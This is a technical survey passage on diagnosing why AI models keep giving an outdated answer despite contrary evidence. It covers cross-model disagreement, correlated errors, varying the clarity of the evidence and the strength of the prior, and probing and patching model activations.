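### Comparing one model with its peers

Fully separate models from different developers avoid the shared history, and Hamidieh and colleagues used them to catch errors that a model repeats on every sample. They score one model at a time. If s(a, b) is the similarity in meaning of two answers, from 0 to 1, then

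within-model dissimilarity = 1 − average s between two of the model's own answers,

cross-model dissimilarity = 1 − average s between one of its answers and one from another model.

Their measure of cross-model disagreement is the second minus the first. They call the three quantities aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty.

Let s be 1 when two answers give the same name and 0 when they give different names. A model that always answers "Lind" has a within-model dissimilarity of 0. If its peers always answer "Haddad", the cross-model dissimilarity and the difference are both 1. If the model instead answers "Haddad" 60% of the time and "Lind" 40%, its within-model dissimilarity is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48, its cross-model dissimilarity is 0.40, and the difference is −0.08. The measure is negative here even though the model differs from its peers. It works best for models that always give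 the same answer.

The experiments support this. Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on ten tasks: seven question sets, school mathematics, translation from German and summarization. They pooled the tasks and divided the answers into thirds by within-model dissimilarity. In the third with the least dissimilarity, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. The gap narrowed as models became less consistent. It was also present in the most consistent 5% of answers, where resampling one model would reveal almost nothing.

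The method is useful but modest as a general error detector. On the pooled tasks, cross-model dissimilarity had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for within-model dissimilarity. The difference between the two was often weak on its own, with an AUROC from 0.31 to 0.91 depending on the model and task. Some of the largest gains also rest on few errors. Each task had 100 prompts, and on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, each model got only three to seven wrong. The 0.15 gain on HotpotQA is more reliable because each model made 29 to 42 errors.

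The measure worked better on tasks with a single correct answer than on summaries, where models can differ and all be right. Questions about who runs a company have a single correct answer, so they suit the measure.

Applying the method to stale priors raises two problems. The published formula for within-model dissimilarity counts the pairing of each answer with itself, which lowers the estimate by a tenth with ten answers and by half with two. Leaving out those pairs fixes this. The more serious problem is that the score measures distance from the group, not from the truth. If four models learned their facts before the handover and a fifth learned them after it, only the fifth will answer "Haddad", and it will get the highest score.

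#### Letting another model read the answer

A cheaper test has a second model read the first one's answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compute the *cross-model perplexity*,

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t)),

where p is the second model's probability for each of the answer's T tokens, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If "Lind" is one token and the second model gives it a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 50. If the second model also believes in Lind and gives the name 0.8, it is 1.25.

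On MMLU, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The second model didn't need to be more capable, as pairs of similar size from different families did as well as any. On TriviaQA, where models must recall a name or fact, a stronger second model helped. The signal fails when both models make the same mistakes. With Qwen2.5 reading Mistral's answers on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85.

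As an alternative, Gorbett and Jana also let the second model answer the question and checked whether the two models' answers matched. This did slightly better on MMLU (0.76 against 0.75 on the pairs they compared) and far better on school mathematics (0.90 against 0.62). Its disadvantage is the compute needed to generate answers to millions of queries. Someone investigating one failure needs much less compute, and gets a name to sort into the memory, evidence or "neither" bin.

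### Errors that different models share

These comparisons rest on the assumption that separately trained models make different mistakes, which is only partly true. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating job applicants. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

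| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random choice | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. In the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74%. These models are now old, and if the trend has continued, agreement between today's much stronger models is weaker evidence that their answer is right.

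Models can also be related without outsiders knowing it. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. A Llama vision-language model and a text-only relative of the model it was built from gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. Adding vision evidently left most of the text model's errors in place, so a text-only relative's answers are not an independent check on a vision-language model's prior.

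Some of this agreement may not be error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models missed. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 chose the same option on six others. Checking turned up a flaw in the test itself. When every model rejects the "right" answer, it makes sense to reread the press release before blaming the models.

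How much do shared errors weaken a comparison of two models? If they are wrong about a share p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity to show why choosing models from different families helps less than one would hope. Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of the false claims, so disagreement exposes about half of each model's errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the shared errors only to 8.2%, because both models would accept 4% of the false claims even if their errors were independent.

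The correlations in this example are averages within and across families, measured on 15 open models using small classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. The rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it was no lower across families. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate model in a pair. Which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family, with rates of shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29%.

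Gorbett and colleagues also gave the models each claim together with its opposite. If both models accept both "Lind runs the company" and "Lind no longer runs the company", they must share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true. But a stale prior should lead a model to accept the old claim and reject its opposite. Those answers are consistent, so the check is likely to miss the error.

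Adding more models doesn't remove shared error. If N models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, applied this to seven language models making simulated trades. After removing the part of each trade that responded to mispricing, they found a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which adding more models could not reduce below 0.010. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar result for grading, in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

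Ross and colleagues also found more correlation among more capable models, but no significant effect of sharing a provider. With only 21 pairs, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues report.

### Agreement among models with old information

Models can also agree because they are all out of date. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, call this *stale consensus* and derive it for economic forecasters. Their forecasters follow a quantity that drifts around a long-run average, as a company's growth rate might. A share ρ of any deviation from the average survives from one period to the next, and the quantity's long-run variance is S². One forecaster last saw the true value m periods ago and the other saw it g periods before that. Both make the best possible forecast of the current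 value, which means relying more on the long-run average as their information ages. Their expected squared disagreement is

D = S²ρ^(2m)(1 − ρ^(2g)).

With S = 1, ρ = 0.9 and g = 2:

| Age of the newer information, m | Disagreement, D | Error variance, newer information | Error variance, older information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.344 | 0 | 0.344 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.651 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.878 | 0.920 |

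From the first row to the last, disagreement falls by almost 90% while both forecasts get much worse. In every row, D equals the difference between the two error variances, so disagreement measures how much worse the older information is than the newer, but not the error that the two forecasts share.

This is a theorem about ideal forecasters, not an experiment on language models. The fall in D depends on the forecasters moving their predictions toward the long-run average. Shrestha and colleagues show that if the quantity wanders with no average to return to, D stays the same however old the information is. D would also stay constant if each model repeated the last value it had learned, which seems a more natural description of answers like "Lind" or "$40 million". In the example above, D would then be 2(1 − ρ²), or 0.38, at every age.

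The same is true of names. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of changing its chief executive each year, former ones never return, and every model names the last one it learned of. Two models with cutoffs a year apart will name different people 10% of the time, however old their data is. But the chance that the newer model is out of date is 10% one year after its cutoff and 27% after three. Under all of these assumptions, the models' errors grow as their shared information ages, but their disagreement doesn't.

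Shrestha and colleagues suggest that systems combining several AI agents should record when each agent obtained its information. In a comparison of models, this means listing each model's training cutoff beside its answer. If five models all have cutoffs before last spring, their agreement is not evidence of who took over a position that spring.

### Which readings are safe

High between-model spread shows that some models are wrong, because they are naming different people for a post that only one person holds. Low spread alone doesn't show whether any are wrong, and its meaning depends on how the models answered closed-book. For models that have each answered several times, the table pairs the pattern of answers before they were given the press release with the pattern after.

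| Closed-book | Open-book | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "Lind" | All "Lind" | The models share a cause of failure | Whether it is an old belief, a misreading or an illegible page |
| All "Lind" | Some "Haddad", some "Lind" | At least some models can read the name | Whether the others read worse or hold firmer priors |
| Different names | Each repeats its own | The release carried little weight | Whether the priors are firm or the page is illegible |
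| Different names | All "Hadley" | The models share a misreading | Whether the fault is in the page or in a common component |
| Different names | New and varied wrong names | The models misread the page in different ways | Whether firm priors would also have caused trouble |

The second row is especially useful because no model knew of Haddad beforehand. The name almost certainly came from the release, so a completely illegible scan can't explain the failures. The third row is the equivalent, for names, of a slope near one when regressing open-book answers on closed-book answers. It has the same weakness, because a model that can barely read the scan also falls back on what it already believed.

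Training seeds of one model will rarely produce the results in the last three rows, because they tend to start from the same closed-book answer. Models with different training data can produce them, but these models also differ in how well they read, so a disagreement between them may reflect reading ability as much as belief. Separating the two requires using the same models and varying either how legible the page is or how strongly the models hold the belief it contradicts.

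## Changing the clarity of the evidence and the strength of the prior

When a model keeps answering "Lind" and comparisons with other models don't show why, the next step is to change the evidence or the model's prior belief and see how its answers change. One can present the same press release in another form, so that the model reads it afresh, or make the release easier or harder to read. One can also strengthen or weaken the model's belief that Lind runs the company.

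### What each cause predicts

The two faulty models in the revenue example both had a gain of 0.1. One had a prior three times as firm as the baseline model's, and the other had three times as much reading noise. Suppose a clean copy of the release brings the reading noise back to the baseline level. The noisy model's gain rises to 0.5, and its average answer goes from $41 million to $45 million. The clean copy doesn't change the answers of the model with the firm prior, because its reading noise was already at the baseline level. Bringing the prior back to its baseline width instead helps only the model with the firm prior.

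This works only because each change restores one quantity to an ordinary level. Halving the reading noise of both models instead would raise the gain from 0.1 to 0.31 in both, because the gain depends only on the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. A clearer page can therefore help even a model whose problem is its prior. To interpret the improvement, we need to know roughly how well the model reads similar pages that don't contradict its beliefs.

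The spread over fresh readings is also easy to misread, because it first rises and then falls as a page gets clearer. In this example, the clean copy raises the noisy reader's spread from $3 million to $5 million.

For names, the predictions are as follows.

| Change | If the model misreads the release | If a stale prior outweighs it |
|---|---|---|
| Present the release in another form | The answers vary and include other wrong names | "Lind" almost every time |
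| Replace a poor copy with a clean one | More "Haddad" | Little change |
| Weaken the belief in Lind | Fewer "Lind", but other wrong names remain | More "Haddad" |
| Strengthen the belief in Lind | "Lind" replaces some of the other names | "Lind" even more often |

A nearly illegible page is again an exception. Fresh readings of it also give "Lind" almost every time, so only the clean copy reveals this case.

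### Taking a fresh reading

Repeated samples can agree on a misreading because they all start from the same encoding of the image. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering the image breaks that agreement. They took pictures that Qwen2.5-VL had described wrongly and sorted them by how definite the model's internal representation of the image was. They measured this by converting the representation of each part of the image into probabilities over words and averaging the entropies. With the original pictures, repeated sampling gave high semantic entropy only where the representation was indefinite. When they pooled answers across slightly altered versions of the pictures, semantic entropy was also high where the representation was definite. In one example, a model that called a bag a "pouch" in every sample answered "pouch", "bag" and "pocket" across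 altered versions.

This result fits the prediction for misreadings, but it doesn't prove that misreading caused the errors. The pictures came from ViLP, a collection that Vankadaru and DuTell use as a source of conflicts between an image and a model's prior. A model that gives the image and its prior almost equal weight might also change its answer when the picture changes slightly.

*VL-Uncertainty* (2024) blurs the image and rewords the question together. Ta and colleagues instead crossed several rewordings with several versions of each image, and grouped the answers by meaning. On average, 37 to 54% of the answers in a group came from a single rewording, depending on the model, and 35 to 43% came from a single version of the image, so the wording seems to have influenced the answers more than the image did. This may partly be because the rewordings were larger changes. In a separate embedding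 model, rewording moved the input nearly five times as far as altering the image did. Either way, the result is another reason to keep the question fixed. Blurring is also a poor way to get a fresh reading, because it makes the image less clear.

When a model answers several versions of an input, the total entropy of its answers is the average entropy within each version plus the disagreement between versions, just as it splits within and between models when there are several models. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this split to find ambiguous questions. For a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", a second model writes several clarifications, each naming a different country, and GPT-3.5 answers every clarified version. On 200 questions, disagreement between versions identified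 the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for ordinary semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the clarifications.

For the press release, the versions could be photographs. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a given photograph, but across ten photographs it answers "Lind" for six, "Hadley" for two and "Maddox" for two. The disagreement between photographs is 0.95 and the average entropy within a photograph is zero, which points to misreading. If the model instead answers "Lind" 90% of the time and "Haddad" 10% of the time on every photograph, the disagreement is zero and the average entropy is 0.33, which fits a stale prior better. The parallel with Hou's method isn't exact, because a clarification adds information and a new photograph doesn't. *Can Multiple Responses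 from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) infers the source of uncertainty from answers to the original question alone, so it can't separate two faults that produce the same answers.

#### Reordering text

Reordering the material is an easy way to get a fresh reading of text. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 vision-language models the same material in six orders and counted how often the six answers were not all the same. The average was 41% for reordered passages of evidence and 26% for reordered ranked documents.

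These figures include variation not caused by order. As a control, Paruchuri and colleagues sent two Gemini models the same order six times at temperature zero. On medical questions with retrieved passages, reordering changed the answers in 20% of cases for one model and 21% for the other, but repeating a single order changed them in 11% and 15%. More than half of the apparent effect of order would therefore have appeared without reordering. Any test that resamples a model's reading of the evidence needs this kind of control. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the control on only a few combinations of model and task, and they found that subtracting it no longer gave a stable estimate at temperatures of 0.7 or more.

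Reordering the prompt can also change how much a piece of evidence affects the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models one correct and one incorrect document on a biomedical question. Reversing the two documents changed 18.6% of the answers on average, and every model was more accurate when the correct document came first. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the start or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle. Moving the sentence that names Haddad is therefore more like changing its clarity than having the model read it again.

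It is safer to leave that sentence in place and rearrange everything else. In a check of this kind, *Mixing Matters* (2026) found that shuffling the irrelevant documents around the useful one changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. Some individual answers may still have changed, since gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

Some disagreement between orders arises after the model has read the evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models worked through simulated medical cases, and reordering the earlier findings changed 29 to 53% of the final outcomes. Where the researchers could compare a model's beliefs after the same findings in two orders, most models held similar beliefs both times but still reached different outcomes in 6 to 21% of these comparisons.

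### Degrading two sources at once

Researchers can change the clarity of the evidence in measured steps instead of taking fresh readings at one level. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman did this in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), using 2,765 examples in which a passage and an image support different answers. A passage might describe a gray sky while the photograph shows a blue one. The examples came from scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. The team blurred each image at six levels, from none to heavy, and replaced the passage's words with random ones in six steps, from none to all. They gave the resulting 36 versions of each example to four open models.

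They measured preference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers:

s = log [p(passage's answer) / p(image's answer)].

The score is positive if the model prefers the passage's answer and zero if it is indifferent. For answers of several tokens, the team used the average log-probability per token, so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage. They took the score with the question alone, which gives the prior π, then with the passage added, with the image added, and with both. The strength of a source's evidence is the amount by which it moves the score away from the prior:

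e(text) = s(text) − π, and e(image) = s(image) − π.

With both sources present, the predicted score is

s(both) = w(text) × e(text) + w(image) × e(image) + π,

where the weights w are the same for all examples in a dataset, but differ between models.

Suppose a model slightly favors the passage's answer before it sees either source, with a prior of π = 0.5. The passage alone brings the score to 3.5, and the image alone brings it to −1.5. Subtracting the prior gives text evidence of 3 and image evidence of −2. With weights of 0.6 for text and 0.9 for images, the predicted score for both together is 1.8 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the model should prefer the passage's answer with 62% probability.

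Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on versions with at most one degraded source and tested them on new examples in which both were degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variance in the scores for three models, and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that follows whichever source is more decisive by itself explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, which suggests that the models blend the two sources. Setting both weights to one reduced the explained variance by 14 to 32 points. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other increased it by at most 0.1 points, so the two contributions seem to be additive.

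The team also tested other kinds of damage by blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages to be progressively vaguer. The weights from the first experiment predicted the new scores almost as well as weights fitted to the new data.

#### Strong evidence and heavy weighting

A model may side with a passage because the passage shifts its prediction a lot or because the model gives text extra weight, and the formula distinguishes the two. In the table, a value above one means that text has the advantage. Each range covers the three datasets. The evidence values come from undamaged inputs, and the weighting values come from the fitted weights.

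| Model | Strength of text evidence relative to image evidence | Weight on text relative to image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

The passages provided stronger evidence than the images for every model, probably because a passage states its answer outright while a model has to interpret an image. Qwen3.5 gave images more weight on all three datasets. It leaned towards the image on scanned documents, where the text evidence was 1.4 times as strong as the image evidence, but towards the passage on real-world scenes, where the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong. Its weights hardly changed between the two settings, though someone who looked only at its answers might conclude that it gave more weight to images in the first and to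 text in the second.

Strength and weight are harder to separate for the press release. It is the only source, so its evidence is defined as the difference between the open-book and closed-book scores. A small difference could mean that the model got little from the page, or that it got the name but discounted it. Barua and colleagues could separate strength from weight because they measured each source alone and then measured how much it counted next to a competitor. Here the competitor is a belief in the model's weights, so measuring the page alone would require a model without that belief. The nearest substitute is to replace the real names with invented ones.

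### Setting an image against the prior

Barua and colleagues varied both sources of evidence but left the prior as it was. Vankadaru and DuTell studied the conflict that matters more here, between an image and what a model expects to see. They counted a picture as a conflict for a model only if the model gave the expected answer without the image, which left about 400 pictures per model in their main collection. They then fitted the rule

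log-odds that the image wins = a log τ − bπ + c,

where τ is the clarity of the image (1 for an undamaged one, and less as blur or noise increases), π is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without the image, compared with its average over all pictures, and c is a constant.

They fitted the rule to eleven open models with eight different designs. All eleven followed the image more often when it was clearer. They also followed it less often when the prior was stronger, although for Gemma 3 the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also followed the image less as it became less clear. For five of the open models, the team had to blur the image at the size the model receives it. On the three that shrink every image to a fixed small size, the clarity weight a was close to zero when the team blurred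 the full-size image and about 0.3 when they blurred it after resizing.

A correlation with prior strength could be misleading, since pictures that contradict strong expectations may be unusual in other ways. So the team changed the prior for individual pictures on three models by adding words before the statement the model had to complete. The answers moved in the predicted direction. However, the added words change what the model expects in one prompt, not the belief stored in its weights, so this only approximates a firmer or weaker stale prior. Researchers could instead ask about better-known or lesser-known subjects, but Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect of a subject's frequency in training varies between models.

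Clarity and prior strength appeared to act independently in these data. For the seven models where the team set the blur at a fixed input size, the heaviest blur lowered the image's share of wins by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. *DO-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of how often models of four sizes overlook objects. Prompts that created a stronger expectation raised the error rate at every level of visual evidence. For most of the models, clearer evidence lowered the error rate by about the same amount whatever the prompt.

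*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an additive rule for text with one extra parameter. The evidence adds to the log-odds of the answer it supports, and the model multiplies its prior log-odds by a factor that depends on the model and the subject. If the factor is above one, the model relies on its prior more than it did before it saw the evidence. If this rule is right, a model could keep an old belief despite the evidence because the belief is strong or because the model amplifies a belief of ordinary strength. The factor can also be below one. Barua and colleagues found that Qwen3.5's scores fitted best when the prior counted for only 53 to 66% of its measured strength.

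Making the evidence clearer helps only if it restores information the model was missing. When Vankadaru and DuTell heavily blurred a whole picture and then restored just the unexpected object, all nine models they tested followed the image rather than their prior 10 to 35 percentage points more often. Restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference, and sharpening the object in an unblurred picture had no effect. The equivalent for the press release is to restore only the sentence about the succession and, in a separate control version, only a sentence of similar length about something else. The opposite test is to remove only the relevant part, as *VLM-UQBench* (2026) does by covering the region of an image that the question refers to. This shows how the model answers when it is given a page without the evidence.

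### Why a reliable average doesn't diagnose one answer

Clarity and prior strength have consistent effects, but in Vankadaru and DuTell's data they explain only 3 to 10% of the deviance on pictures not used in the fitting. Deviance measures how badly a rule predicts yes-or-no outcomes, much as variance does for numbers. The AUROC was 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

LLaVA-1.5 followed about 73% of undamaged images, and its fitted prior weight b was 0.22. Even when the prior is two log-odds units stronger than average, which makes the odds in favor of the expected answer about seven times higher, the model is predicted to follow about 64% of images. When it doesn't follow the image, something else about the picture, such as the size of the unexpected object, may well be responsible.

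Barua and colleagues explained far more of the variation, partly because they measured how much each image and passage moved the model. A blur setting is the same for every picture, but it can make an invoice number unreadable while leaving the sky visibly blue. Barua and colleagues also used a continuous score as their outcome, which contains more information than a win or a loss. The two sets of percentages are therefore not directly comparable, but they suggest measuring how a change affects the particular page rather than relying on how blur affects models in general.

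Even a perfect additive rule wouldn't always identify a single cause. Suppose a poor scan adds 1 unit of log-odds in favor of "Haddad", and the prior favors "Lind" by 2 units. The total of −1 gives "Haddad" a probability of 27% if these are the only two answers. A clean copy that adds 4 units would raise the total to 2 and the probability to 88%. Removing the prior but keeping the poor scan would raise the total to 1 and the probability to 73%. Either change makes "Haddad" the more likely answer, so someone who tried only one would confidently blame whichever factor they had changed.

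In such a case, it helps to ask which of the two values is unusual. If the model normally gets 4 units of evidence from a sentence like this one, and its beliefs about other chief executives are typically worth 2 units, the scan is at fault. If most pages give it only 1 unit and its other beliefs are worth much less than 2, the prior is at fault. Sometimes both values are unusual, and the diagnosis should include both causes.

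### Response noise and reliance on the prior

Numerical answers allow a finer analysis than a choice between two names. Ma and colleagues fitted observer models to estimates of lengths and distances. In these observer models, the model being tested first forms an internal estimate, which is a weighted average of the true value and a prior value. It then gives an answer that scatters randomly around this estimate, and the size of the scatter is the *response noise*. The slope of the answers against the true values shows how much the model relies on its prior, and the scatter around the fitted line gives the response noise. A model can therefore rely heavily on its prior and still answer very consistently, or give erratic answers without relying on it much.

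The simplest of these observer models treats the reading as exact, so fitting it to data counts any error in the reading as response noise. Fresh readings and repeated samples can separate reading noise from response noise. Suppose a model answers the revenue question many times for each of many photographs, and its answers have a standard deviation of $1 million within a photograph and about $3.2 million overall. Variances add, so the variance between photographs is 3.2² − 1², or about 9, which is a standard deviation of about $3 million. This is Gn in the Gaussian model, and dividing it by the gain gives the reading noise.

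Ma and colleagues also note that a straight line is ambiguous, because a model could produce it by using a fixed prior or by habitually answering near the middle of the range. They therefore put more trust in how a model responds to change. Their score adds one point each time the fitted weight on the prior stays the same or rises after a change that should raise it, such as blurring the image. It subtracts a point when the weight falls, and gives no point if the model has nearly stopped using the stimulus. With five changes in each of three tasks, the score runs from −15 to 15. It counts only the direction of each shift, because the right size depends on how accurately the model perceives the stimulus to begin with.

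They also tested whether the spread of a model's estimates predicts how it weights two sources. Under Bayes' rule, the source that gives less variable estimates should count for more. If a model's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 from text and 3 from a picture, the text should get 90% of the weight. In the maze task, GPT-5 Mini relied on pictures more than this rule allows, so the spread of a model's estimates from one source doesn't reliably predict how much that source will influence its answers.

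### From preferences to spread

Barua and colleagues and Vankadaru and DuTell both compared the probabilities of two prepared answers to a single input, and neither group measured spread across samples. If these were the only possible answers and the model replied without reasoning, one could calculate the spread from the preference. For example, a preference of 62% would produce an entropy of 0.66 over many samples. But averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes this conversion invalid, and so does leaving out every other answer. A model that usually misreads the name as "Hadley" could still show a clear preference for "Lind" over "Haddad".

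Barua and colleagues compared their scores with what the models chose after reasoning freely about the two options. They kept only the cases in which a model's choice didn't depend on the order of the options, which were roughly three quarters or more of the total. The choice matched the score in 75 to 82% of these cases, but in only 63 to 69% of those with the weakest preferences. The scores are therefore least reliable when preferences are weak, which is also when repeated samples should vary most.

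The two studies can still help predict how spread should change. If clarity and prior strength add in log-odds, the entropy over "Lind" and "Haddad" is highest when they balance. As the page becomes clearer, the answers should go from nearly all "Lind", through a mixture, to nearly all "Haddad". With a stronger prior, the mixture appears only on a clearer page. It is therefore useful to measure how clear the page must be before half the answers are "Haddad", since the spread on any one page could be the same for very different priors. A model that reads badly also needs a clearer page, but it will need one for an invented company as well.

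Training can also change the spread when the prior and the evidence stay the same. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games, so they knew exactly how firm each prior should be. In one type of game, a key usually opens a chest, but a few locks have changed and need a hammer. Each time the key fails, it is more likely that the lock has changed. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability under Bayes' rule is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The models came close to this, giving the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%.

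The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior, and rewarded them for getting past the obstacle. Training lowered the probability of choosing the hammer after one failure to 10% and raised it after two failures to 77%. The entropy of the choice dropped from 0.53 to 0.33 after one failure and from 0.69 to 0.54 after two, although the models had seen the same failures as before training. This is one way post-training can make a model answer consistently without a firm belief.

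This training can also entrench an old belief. When the original games hardly ever showed a player switching to the hammer in time, the models almost never tried it, so they almost never earned a reward for it. Reinforcement learning then cut the small probability they gave to switching by a quarter to a half, even though switching was the better choice. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that much longer training could reverse this in most cases, once the models had succeeded with the hammer by chance often enough.

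## Checking the diagnosis inside the model

Changing the page or the prior shows which of them affects the answer, but not what information the model represented internally before answering. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token at every layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward module can add facts learned in training. The model predicts its next word from the last position in the prompt, the *answer position*. To answer "Haddad", it has to move the name to that position from the positions that hold the press release.

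Researchers can follow the name by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the page's answer from the activations. They can also *patch* activations, copying them from one run into another to see whether the answer changes, or remove or amplify individual attention heads. Under the simplest account of each fault, the results would be as follows.

| Test | If the model misreads the release | If a stale prior outweighs it |
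|---|---|---|
| Probe for who took over | Less accurate when the model answers "Lind" | Equally accurate whatever the model answers |
| Replace the page's activations with those from a clean copy | More "Haddad" | Little change |
| Remove heads that bring in the remembered name | Other wrong names | More "Haddad" |
| Amplify heads that copy from the page | More "Hadley" or other misreadings | More "Haddad" |

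### Reading the evidence with a probe

A common kind of probe is logistic regression, which calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, p is the probability of one of two labels, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to labeled examples. For the press release, one could write several hundred releases about different companies, half saying that A succeeds B and half that B succeeds A, and train the probe to tell who took over. A probe that only detected the name "Haddad" would prove little, because the name enters the network with its own token whether or not the model understands the sentence.

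Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained probes in their study of the blue banana and other recolored objects. On all ten models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures a model answered correctly and pictures it answered from memory. The distance between a model's activations for the blue banana and for a yellow one predicted its answer barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53.

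These results fit a stale prior much better than a misreading. But a recolored photograph may differ from an ordinary one in more than color, and a probe could succeed by merely detecting that something about the banana is odd. The team acknowledges that probes trained on labels for specific attributes would be a more targeted test.

### Why a successful probe doesn't prove use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* with questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then asked the model the same questions with a plain gray image in place of the picture. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

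| Direction | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy with the picture | Model's accuracy with a gray image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

The probe did best on "above" and "below", where removing the picture made no difference to the model. When Liao's team amplified the part of the activations that distinguishes "above" from "below", the model's accuracy rose from 59 to 79%. The same change raised accuracy by 19 points with the gray image and 21 with the real picture, so the gain came from something other than hidden visual knowledge.

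Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the model's habit of answering "above". But "below" was correct for 69% of these questions, so a constant habit alone could not give a probe 94% accuracy. The probe may also be using the objects named in the question, since some things are usually above others, or visual information in the activations that the model ignores. Training the probe on runs with gray images would help decide between these explanations. The equivalent control for the press release is a blank page, which should reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

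On questions about front and behind, the model did worse than chance with the picture and moved back towards chance without it, so it was using the picture but getting the direction backwards. Seven of the eight models the team examined showed the same reversal. A model that confuses who succeeded whom makes a similar mistake. Swapping the two names in the release would distinguish this mistake from a stale prior, because a model that reverses the order would now answer "Haddad", while one with a stale prior would still answer "Lind".

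### Following the evidence by patching

Patching tests whether activations affect the answer, which a probe can't do. Vankadaru and DuTell used it to find where in the network an image's evidence reaches the answer position. They measured the *margin*, m, which is the model's score for the image's answer minus its score for the prior's answer. Converting a picture to gray removes some of its evidence and usually lowers the margin. They ran each model on the original picture, overwrote some of its activations with those from the gray copy, and calculated how much of the drop this reproduced:

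share = [m(original) − m(patched)] / [m(original) − m(gray)].

If the margin is 2 for the original picture, 0 for the gray copy and 0.5 after patching, the share is 75%. The table gives the shares for LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers.

| Layers patched | Patching the image's positions | Patching the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100% | 0% |
| 12–15 | 95% | 12% |
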